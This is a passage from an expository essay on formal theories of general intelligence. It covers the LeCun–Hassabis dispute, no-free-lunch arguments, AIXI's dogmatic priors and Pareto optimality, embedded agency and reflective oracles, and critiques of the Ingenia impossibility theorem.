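- He claims that no program can determine in general whether an agent is an AGI, so an AI could not verify this about itself or a successor. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what programs do. But Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, including ones that never stop, while Majumdar's agents have a limited budget of time. For a finite family of tasks that a computer can simulate and score, a checker could run the agent on all of them.

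Despite these problems, it is still true that people who disagree about whether a system is general may simply have different tasks in mind. Legg and Hutter's measure also fits his scheme. Its family is all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, with no limit on computation. Legg and Hutter make these choices once for every agent instead of leaving them open.

### Defining general intelligence by explanations

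Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that a definition shouldn't refer to current human tasks, because prehistoric humans had general intelligence without ever having done a modern job. He defines an AGI as a non-biological system whose ability to create and improve explanatory knowledge is limited only by the laws of physics. Explanatory knowledge accounts for what we observe by proposing mechanisms we don't observe. It also lets us infer what would happen if someone intervened, and it grows through a cycle of conjecture, criticism and correction. Thomas takes these ideas from the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch.

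Under this definition, a pocket calculator is clearly not intelligent, because it contains knowledge but never learns. Evolution isn't intelligent either, because the knowledge about survival that it creates and stores in DNA isn't explanatory. Thomas thinks many modern AI systems combine high competence with low intelligence. Training a language model only selects among the functions its design can express, and he argues that a general intelligence must be able to enlarge its own set of hypotheses.

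A fixed set of hypotheses need not limit a learner in principle. Universal induction never adds a hypothesis, but it starts with every program and so covers every computable pattern. Thomas's requirement makes more sense for a learner with limited resources, which can consider only a small part of that set at a time and has to decide where to look next.

The definition names no tasks, but Thomas's measures still require someone to choose them. One measure counts the new questions about interventions that a system becomes able to answer, per unit of cost. His example is a climate model that can simulate a doubling of carbon dioxide once it includes the effects of clouds. Someone has to choose the family of questions and give each one a weight. Another measure counts new explanations that survive tests, weighted by the tests' severity, and someone has to choose the tests. A finite record also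 can't confirm that a system's ability to produce new explanations is "unbounded", because a system that has produced them for fifty years may still be about to run out.

The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence more briefly as the capacity to adapt to one's environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources" (quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, 2026). This definition also names no tasks, but it gives no way to rank two systems that adapt well to different environments.

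### LeCun and Hassabis

This disagreement became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which is itself highly specialised, and that our apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.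 He described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

The dispute mixes three different things that people might mean by "general":

- being good at everything
- being able to learn anything computable, given enough resources
- learning quickly across a wide but limited range of tasks

LeCun's chess example shows that humans aren't good at everything. Hassabis agrees, but argues that they could learn anything computable. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly uses "general intelligence" to mean the capacity to become competent in any domain, given enough time and information. Hassabis also finds it amazing that humans invented chess and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, but this is evidence only that humans can learn a wide range of things, which Chollet could accept.

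His appeal to Turing machines is also less conclusive than it looks. A universal machine can carry out any computation once someone gives it the program, but learning requires finding the program from experience. A new laptop is a universal machine apart from its finite memory, but it won't learn French just from being exposed to French speech. Thomas also compares general intelligences to universal Turing machines, but only as an analogy. He argues that any two general intelligences could recreate each other's explanations because both can discover and correct errors without limit, an ability his definition of general intelligence already requires.

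Putnam's argument also disproves the literal claim that a brain or an AI model can learn anything computable. If the brain or model is itself computable, there is some computable sequence it can't learn to predict, even with unlimited time and data. A limited version of the claim is true in principle. Legg proved in 2006 that one short program can learn to predict every sequence that other programs generate within a certain time limit, though this program is far too slow to use.

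### Does no free lunch make true generality infeasible?

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that humans are general in either of Hassabis's two senses. They argue that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. That is true of any finite system, but nearly all possible functions are tables of inputs and outputs with no pattern, so failing to learn them matters little.

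They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and argue that the popular definitions don't meet these requirements. They consider Chollet's definition inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general while admitting that it is limited. This objection is mostly about the word "general", since we call some doctors general practitioners without expecting them to treat every illness.

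Goldfeder and colleagues' case against feasibility is more substantial. They argue that any definition covering everything computable conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as the result that no single algorithm works best for every problem. The summary is fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can be very good at a wide range of problems without being the best at each of them.

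The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. Averaged uniformly over all functions, a program that specialises in protein folding does no better than a generalist or a random guesser. The specialist does better at protein folding because real proteins aren't a uniform sample of possibilities. If real problems have structure, the theorem doesn't rule out a learner that exploits structure in many fields. Legg and Hutter's weights aren't uniform, so some agents are better than others under their measure.

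Goldfeder and colleagues are right that nobody can build a system that masters everything computable. Putnam's argument proves this for prediction, and the enormous running times of Levin search and similar methods suggest that even much weaker goals are out of reach. But a scale can rank systems even if none reaches the maximum, which answers their objection that Legg and Hutter's definition is infeasible because no finite system could perform well in so many environments. They also object that the definition emphasises ability over adaptability, but an agent has to learn about each environment while collecting rewards there, so adaptability is a large part of what the score measures.

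Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will outperform it. This assumes that the system must prepare for every task separately and in advance. A learner can instead wait to see which tasks come up, and what it learns from one may help with others, as in Baxter's theory of related tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that related tasks can help each other, but point out that tasks can also compete for a model's capacity and worsen performance on each other. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the system, so it is an empirical question.

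In place of AGI, they propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has this if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. This is a version of learning quickly over a wide but limited range. They say it is closest to Chollet's definition. The main difference is that they don't want human performance as the benchmark.

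They need the word "useful" to exclude an infinite number of pointless tasks, but they leave its definition open and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. That choice matters a great deal for measurement. Suppose one system learns a new language in 2 days and a new laboratory technique in 12, while another takes 5 days for either. If both kinds of task count equally, the second system is faster, averaging 5 days against 7. If languages account for four fifths of the value, the first system's average falls to 4 days, making it the faster system.

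## What changes when the learner acts on the world and is part of it?

The guarantees of universal induction apply to a learner that only observes. Its predictions don't affect the data, and it finds out the right answer after every guess. An agent's actions change what happens next, and the agent never finds out what its other options would have led to. The main formal model of a universal agent is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000 and which combines Solomonoff's mixture with planning for reward.

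### AIXI's equation

At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the rule for an optimal agent in a form equivalent to this:

aₜ = argmax_aₜ Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

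It is easiest to read from right to left:

- ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the probability of those percepts if the agent takes those actions. Every program that outputs the percepts when it reads the actions contributes to it, with the same weight as in Solomonoff's prior. A program must output each percept before it reads the next action, so later actions can't affect earlier percepts.
- (rₜ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until step m, the last step the agent cares about.
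- Each Σ adds up the possible percepts at one step, weighted by their probabilities.
- Each max picks the best action at one step, given everything the agent will have seen by then. The argmax at the front gives the action to take now.

Because the maxima and sums alternate, the agent plans to use what it learns. Suppose it can press a left or a right lever, and the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives nothing in one environment, Plain, and 1 in another, Rich. AIXI considers every computable environment, but assume only these two have noticeable weight, 3/4 for Plain and 1/4 for Rich. With ten steps left, pressing left every time earns 5. Pressing right once reveals which environment the agent is in. In Rich it then keeps pressing right and earns 10 in total, and in Plain it goes back to the left lever and earns 4.5. The weighted average is 5.875, so AIXI tries the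 right lever, though it would not with only two steps left.

### Mistakes the agent can't undo

Suppose there is also an environment called Trap, where pressing the right lever once ends all rewards for good. If Trap has a weight of 1/2 and the other two environments have 1/4 each, trying the right lever earns an average of only 3.625 over ten steps, so the agent presses left. Adding more steps doesn't help, because each one adds 0.5 to the value of staying with the left lever and only 0.375 to the value of trying the right one. Since the left lever gives the same reward in all three environments, pressing it provides no evidence about which one is real, and the weights never change.

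If the environment is really Rich, this agent loses half a point on every step, so its total loss grows without limit. A predictor that gave the truth a weight of 1/4 would have a total regret of at most 2 bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. They cite Laurent Orseau's earlier *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* for the result that AIXI fails to approach the best possible reward in some computable environments.

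A bolder agent would do well in Rich and lose everything in Trap. No agent can do well in both, because it can't tell them apart until it presses the right lever, and in Trap it can't recover after that. So no agent can be guaranteed to approach the optimum in every computable environment. Such guarantees do exist for narrower classes in which an agent can recover from any mistake. One example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always return to any earlier situation, though the guarantee requires it to look far enough ahead.

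### The dogmatic prior

The Trap example used weights chosen by hand. Leike and Hutter show that a reference machine can produce the same effect for almost any behaviour. Take any computable *policy* π, a rule that fixes an action for every history, and any universal mixture ξ. They construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. From the first deviation onwards, ν pays zero reward for ever. The new mixture is

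ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so ξ′ is as universal as ξ.

Let ε be 0.01, and scale the value of a policy so that the highest possible value is 1. Rescaling the weights gives ν about 99% and ξ about 1%. If the agent deviates from π, it expects at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099. If it follows π, it expects the value that ξ predicts for π. As long as that value is more than 0.01, following π is the only optimal action, so AIXI deviates only when it expects almost nothing from π. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so its experience cannot refute ν.

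In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right and the others wrong, an AIXI that is dogmatic about π and looks far enough ahead will also get a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get half. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself.

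In prediction, the invariance theorem limits the damage from a bad choice of machine, but AIXI has no such protection. By Leike and Hutter's count, programs for the original machine need only about 7 extra bits on the dogmatic one when ε is 0.01. Switching to the dogmatic machine would therefore add at most about 7 bits to a predictor's total loss over an infinite sequence, but it may cause AIXI to lose nearly all the reward it could have had at every step.

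Requiring short interpreters in both directions would not exclude such machines when π is simple. The interpreter in the other direction mainly has to describe π and ε, so it's also short if π is as simple as "always press left". Leike and Hutter say that their machines should count as unnatural and hope the examples will help in the search for natural ones.

They also describe an *indifference prior*, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's first m actions with m random bits before any environment reads them. All actions then have the same expected results, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss, because even its shortest program has more than m bits.

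### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In 2010 Hutter still counted Pareto optimality among the results supporting the claim that AIXI is universally optimal, though he said these results weren't strong enough to settle the matter. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

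The proof shows that for any two different policies, each does better than the other in some environment. Suppose policy B beats policy A in every environment. Because the policies differ, there is some history after which A presses left and B presses right. Some computable environment produces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that presses left and 0 forever to one that presses right. A does better there, so B doesn't beat it in every environment. Even a policy of always pressing the same lever is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

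AIXI gets its top score on the Legg–Hutter measure only if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. If the agent uses a different one, it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. And for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine for which the measure gives that policy a score very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. It is still useful as a definition of planning well given a prior, but no longer as a standard that would require everyone to rank agents in the same way.

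A natural remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable environment, for any choice of reference machine. But the best achievable value is measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has fallen into Trap meets the standard perfectly, since nothing it could do there would earn more. BayesExp also has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

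Inductive bias matters much more for an agent than for a predictor. Data can correct a predictor's poor prior, but an agent can't safely learn by trial which mistakes are fatal. It has to start with roughly the right sense of which actions are dangerous, or get it from someone who has it.

### An agent inside its world

AIXI's equation also assumes that nothing in the environment can alter the agent's reasoning. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but isn't inside the game. A real agent runs on hardware that its environment can heat, copy or switch off. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant surveyed the problems this creates in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

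An agent that is part of the world can't store a complete description of it, because the world contains the agent and everything else. The true hypothesis is therefore too big for the agent to consider, and convergence theorems that assume the true hypothesis is in the agent's hypothesis class don't apply. The agent also can't work out all the consequences of its own program in advance. Logical induction addresses this kind of uncertainty.

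Another difficulty arises when the world contains other agents that are modelling the learner. AIXI has this problem even with unlimited computing power. Its mixture contains only semi-computable environments, and its own choices are not semi-computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is outside the first one's hypothesis class.

The most direct fix is to treat the agent's actions as more data and use one Solomonoff mixture to predict actions and percepts together. Wyeth and Hutter call this *joint AIXI* and show that it can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the reward equals the action the agent has just played, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability the mixture assigns to the reward matching the action never becomes reliably high. Because the mixture's hypotheses must also predict the actions, one that predicts the rewards correctly can lose weight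 to one that predicts the actions better.

The failure may not matter in practice. The sequences that cause it are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Rescaling the mixture's probabilities to add up to one, as Solomonoff preferred, lets the mixture learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance.

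### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

When agents model each other, each needs a hypothesis class that gives some weight to what the others will actually do. Economists call this a *grain of truth*. Hutter described securing it as probably the hardest problem in game theory.

A small game shows why learning is hard when the learner is part of the world. Ann and Bob repeatedly choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each starts out believing that the other either always plays heads or always plays tails, and considers the two equally likely. In the first round Ann plays heads and Bob plays tails. Ann concludes that Bob always plays tails, so she switches to tails to match him. Bob concludes that Ann always plays heads, so he stays with tails. He then sees her play tails, but neither of his hypotheses allows heads followed by tails.

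Adding Ann's actual policy to Bob's class changes Bob's best reply, which may then be missing from Ann's class. Adding that reply to Ann's class changes Ann's policy. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class rich enough to contain the agents who reason with it.

*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, make such a class possible. These oracles supply answers that no program could compute. Given a program and a number p, a reflective oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. Unlike an ordinary halting oracle, it can answer questions about programs that consult the oracle itself.

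A program could seem to create a paradox by querying the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then doing the opposite. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers "no", the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. Here it answers "yes" half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can answer consistently for all programs at once.

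If environments may consult the oracle, one of them can contain an agent that uses the oracle to plan. When two *reflective AIXIs* interact, each therefore has the other in its hypothesis class, and its predictions of the other's actions converge to the truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players with a grain of truth end up close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games, where no player can gain if only they change strategy. Reflective oracles make the grain-of-truth assumption achievable for a very broad hypothesis class.

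Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate such an agent. But they consider it a serious limitation that the agent still needs unbounded computation. Reflective AIXI lets agents model one another by making them all enormously powerful, which doesn't help an agent smaller than its world.

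### Infra-Bayesianism and partial hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, addresses worlds too complicated for the agent's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe one part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the distributions in the set.

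Suppose a world produces a sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. The others come from a process too complex for the agent to model. At each step the agent can guess the next bit, for 1 point if it's right, or pass and take 0.6. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0, and the rest could be anything" is true but incomplete. On the predictable bits, the agent guesses 0 and earns 1. On the others, guessing can't guarantee an average above 0.5, so it passes and earns 0.6. The agent is therefore certain to average 0.8, however complicated the rest of the world is.

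The same idea works for the environment that can defeat joint AIXI. "The reward always matches the action, whatever the actions are" is a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis, and it can't lose weight for failing to predict the actions.

This weakens the requirement on the hypothesis class. The agent no longer needs a complete description of the world, but it still needs a partial one that is both true and useful. If the only true description is "anything could happen", the worst case is terrible under every policy and the theory gives no guidance. Traps also remain harmful, so learning guarantees still need conditions that exclude them. Wyeth and Hutter mention a further development, infra-Bayesian physicalism, as one of the more extreme departures from AIXI's framework.

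### Predicting oneself along with the world

Meulemans and colleagues return to the grain-of-truth problem, but remove AIXI's separation between agent and environment. Their agent's hypotheses are *universes*, programs that generate both its actions and its percepts. The agent therefore updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its percepts, and its own actions can be evidence about other agents.

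Their main illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI agent. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. The expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) for defecting, so cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that is 90% sure the other will make the same choice expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

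Classical game theory rejects this calculation because defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues adopt *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what an agent should expect after learning that it has taken that action. They argue that an embedded agent's choice is part of how the universe unfolds, not an intervention from outside, so ignoring the evidence it provides would only make predictions worse. Philosophers have disputed this for decades. An agent could accept that it is part of its world and still defect, on the grounds that its choice can't change what the copy does.

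Their argument that similarity deserves attention is better supported. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents whose programs are that long takes about 2,000 bits, but describing one with two copies of the same agent takes only about 1,000, plus a short instruction to run the program twice. Solomonoff's prior therefore gives more weight to universes whose agents resemble each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for every reference machine, an agent's beliefs about itself and its beliefs about the environment depend on each other under this prior.

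To put such agents in their own hypothesis class, they adapt reflective oracles and also build an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions. One advantage over a reflective oracle is that when a program runs forever without producing an answer, the inductor leaves out the missing probability instead of assigning it arbitrarily to 0 or 1. However, all agents must share one prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

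With either construction, the agent's predictions converge to the truth about the universe it is in, including its own behaviour and that of similar agents, but this doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies, however bad, is a stable outcome for some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts. This is the same problem as the dogmatic prior, and embeddedness may make it worse. An ordinary agent may expect that pressing the right lever will cause a disaster, and an embedded agent may also treat its own pressing of the lever as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

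Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are uncomputable. They also acknowledge that the agents can predict one another only because they all consult the same oracle, so the agents' agreement is in effect calculated beforehand. They expect any practical version to violate the grain-of-truth assumption. Whether the benefits would remain in that case is an open question, as is how an agent could safely modify its own algorithm.

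### The weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) draws a more radical conclusion from Leike and Hutter's results. Bennett writes an agent's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is its software, f₂ is the interpreter that runs it, and f₃ is the world. AIXI is supposed to be the best choice of f₁, but performance also depends on f₂, so no claim about software alone can be objective. Bennett calls the mistake *computational dualism*, after Descartes, who thought an immaterial mind acted on the body through the pineal gland.

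In Leike and Hutter's theorems, the reference machine determines AIXI's prior. It doesn't come between AIXI's actions and the world, as a faulty processor might, though the notation blurs this distinction. Bennett is still right that AIXI's performance depends on something its definition doesn't specify.

His alternative treats the agent as part of the environment and replaces program length with *weakness*. He starts with a finite vocabulary of statements, each true or false of any state of the world. A hypothesis is a set of these statements that can all be true together. Its weakness is the number of such sets that contain it, which measures how much it leaves open. The learner should choose the weakest hypothesis that fits the examples.

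Suppose the vocabulary is "switch up", "switch down", "lamp on", "lamp off" and "lamp matches switch", where matching means that the lamp is on when the switch is up and off when it is down. In all the examples so far the switch was up and the lamp matched it. Two hypotheses fit:

| Hypothesis | Weakness |
| --- | --- |
| The lamp matches the switch | 7 |
| The switch is up and the lamp matches it | 2 |

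Both hypotheses give the right answer when the switch is up, but only the weaker one also works when the switch is down. In this example, the weaker hypothesis is also the shorter one. Weakness and shortness can favor different hypotheses if the vocabulary has a single term for a very specific situation, because a hypothesis made of that one term is short but allows few possibilities.

Bennett's *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports experiments in which choosing the weakest hypothesis worked substantially better than choosing the one with the shortest description. In related work on binary arithmetic in 2023, he found that the weakest hypotheses generalised at between 1.1 and 5 times the rate of the shortest. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, weakness is computable when the vocabulary is finite. But binary arithmetic is one small domain, and someone had to choose the vocabulary.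 Adding terms changes the counts used to measure weakness and can reverse the ranking of two unrelated hypotheses, much as adding commands to a reference machine changes program lengths.

Bennett also claims to prove that weakness is the best possible criterion if tasks are uniformly distributed. He defines a task as a set of inputs with a set of correct outputs, and assumes that all tasks are equally likely because nothing in the environment favours one goal over another. His definitions don't seem to support the conclusion. For any set of inputs, each hypothesis permits exactly one set of outputs, so it is right for exactly one task with those inputs. A task drawn uniformly is then as likely to suit a strong hypothesis as a weak one, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. In the lamp example, if every input has the switch down, the stronger hypothesis suits the task in which no output is correct.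 Weaker hypotheses gain an advantage if we count only tasks in which every input has a correct output, because they permit outputs for more inputs. That restriction is sensible, but it is an assumption about which tasks will occur.

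## Has it been proved that general intelligence cannot be learned from data?

Putnam's argument and the no-free-lunch theorems presumably limit people as well as machines, so they don't rule out a machine as general as a human. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved the much stronger result that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level intelligence by training a system on data about human behaviour. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they think such a system is possible in principle. But they argue that building it would take astronomical resources, and that any AI made in the next few decades will be at best a decoy.

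### The AI-by-Learning problem

The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. The engineer can draw samples from a distribution D of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors or irrelevant details, and the engineer may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

Each situation is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string from a finite set B. In situation s, a subset B_s of these behaviours counts as human-like. The *AI-by-Learning* problem is to find a program A, at most K bits long, for which

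Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The engineer's method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n².

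Suppose there are 1,024 behaviours, 16 of them are human-like in each situation, and a situation takes 100 bits to describe. Random behaviour then scores 1.5625%. If ε and δ are both 1/n², the engineer needs a program that scores 1.5725%, and the method has to find one only once in 10,000 attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues made the requirements this weak because, if even this problem is infeasible, the problem real engineers face should be harder still.

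### The proof

The proof relies on a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Each input of n bits comes with a label, 0 or 1, and one of two cases is certain to hold:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
- No program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 2^(−nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to determine which case holds. If n is 100 and c is 0.9, the margin above 1/2 in the second case is about 10⁻¹⁹, so the two cases are almost as far apart as they can be. Even so, Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that telling them apart is *NP-hard*, which settled a question that had been open for three decades. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proof of a "yes". A fast (polynomial-time) method for any NP-hard problem would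 give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Suppose some fast method solves AI-by-Learning. We can use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, with one "human-like" label for each input, and setting K equal to k. We run the method many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best score. In the first case a perfect program exists, so the method will eventually find a program that beats 50% by a noticeable margin. No such program exists in the second case, so we can use the best score to determine which case we are in.

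For example, if each run has a 1% chance of producing a program that is right 51% of the time, 300 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Testing each program on about 174,000 fresh examples makes it 95% likely that no useless program reaches 50.5% by luck. The numbers of runs and examples grow only polynomially as the margins shrink, so the procedure is fast. It would solve an NP-hard problem, and van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists, a result they call the *Ingenia theorem*.

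### Does the theorem concern human behaviour?

The reduction works only if the learning method succeeds on every distribution that a program can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr. Ingenia, the engineer, needs only a method that works for human behaviour. In the informal description, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any efficiently sampleable distribution. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on the distributions that arise in Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem therefore shows only that some efficiently computable functions are infeasible to learn, which researchers have known since Valiant's 1984 paper. The rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

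Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "situation" with "image" and "behaviour" with "label", every step still holds, so the proof would show that learning to classify ImageNet is infeasible. But neural networks learned to do this in 2012.

Guerzhoy's simpler example is the task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy for images of any size, yet the same substitution would "prove" it infeasible. The example avoids an objection that could be raised about ImageNet, whose images have a fixed size, whereas the theorem describes what happens as n grows.

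Hirahara's paper also shows how peculiar the hard distributions are. In the first case of Perfect-vs-Chance, the label depends only on whether certain bits of the input contain an odd number of 1s. Each example gives a linear equation about which bits matter, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving such equations, quickly finds a rule that fits. With inputs of 1,000 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, so by the PAC bound for finite classes, about 70,000 examples are enough to get the error down to 1% or less with 95% confidence.

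These distributions are hard to learn only because K limits the program's size. A rule of this kind takes about n bits to write down, one for each bit of the input, and Hirahara's theorem concerns whether a much shorter program would work. If K allowed a program slightly longer than the description of a single situation, these distributions would be easy to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues interpret K as the computer memory available for storing the program, and current AI models take up far more memory than their inputs. Other distributions may be infeasible to learn even with large programs, but Hirahara's theorem doesn't establish that.

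### Could the proof be repaired?

A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical description of that behaviour, which Guerzhoy regards as the first barrier. The real distribution is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at have the regularities of natural images. A repaired proof would have to show that what remains within these constraints is still varied enough to include hard cases.

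Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. Guerzhoy notes that their paper, and van Rooij on social media, treat the requirement that the distributions be efficiently sampleable as significant. This condition excludes some distributions but allows ones in which people usually produce ungrammatical nonsense.

Another possible repair relies on people's ability to follow algorithms. The data on human behaviour might then include inputs and outputs of arbitrary programs, including ciphers that no feasible learner could reconstruct. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is limited. They would need pen and paper, and if the data include their written steps, the algorithm may be much easier to learn. If the data leave out both the steps and a secret key, no learner can predict the result, but neither could a person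 without the key, so this has little to do with intelligence. People also mostly execute published algorithms, so the code may be in the training data.

The low bar makes this repair even harder, because a program can fail on every cipher and still do slightly better than chance overall. Suppose one situation in a hundred is a greeting, and a program greets people back and otherwise acts at random. It beats chance by nearly one percentage point. Unless greetings become vanishingly rare as descriptions of situations get longer, this program satisfies the formal definition. AI-by-Learning therefore looks easy for real human behaviour, and Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing AI systems fail even this standard is hard to believe. A definition that captured general intelligence would need a higher bar, and a proof that meeting it is hard would still have to deal with human behaviour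 in particular.

Guerzhoy's remaining barrier to an impossibility proof is inductive bias. Convolutional networks, the design that succeeded on ImageNet, learn easily from photographs because their structure suits photographs. Some other bias may suit human behaviour equally well. Nobody has shown that one does, but an impossibility proof would have to rule out that possibility.

### One domain and the worst case

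The Ingenia theorem is a *worst-case* result. It implies that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but it doesn't show how hard any particular distribution is. Guerzhoy compares it to SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard, but it can be solved quickly when every clause has at most two variables, a case called 2-SAT. The general hardness of SAT therefore doesn't show that a given formula is hard.

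A single domain raises a further difficulty, because some possible learner always has the answer built in. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program for human behaviour exists, and they let Dr. Ingenia use any conceivable method. One such method ignores the data and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write this method, but a theorem about all possible methods has to cover it. To prove that one domain is hard to learn, we therefore have to limit what the learner may know at the start. This makes the difficulty of a domain relative to an inductive bias, as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest.

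Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, because they removed noise, sampling errors and other complications. Guerzhoy replies that they also made the problem harder, by asking for a method that can handle every distribution. Nothing shows that this change matters less than the simplifications, so the result isn't a lower bound.

They also argue that anyone who says human-level AI is inevitable must provide a feasible procedure that is certain to find it. This demand is fair and doesn't depend on the theorem. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

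### What the hardness results assume

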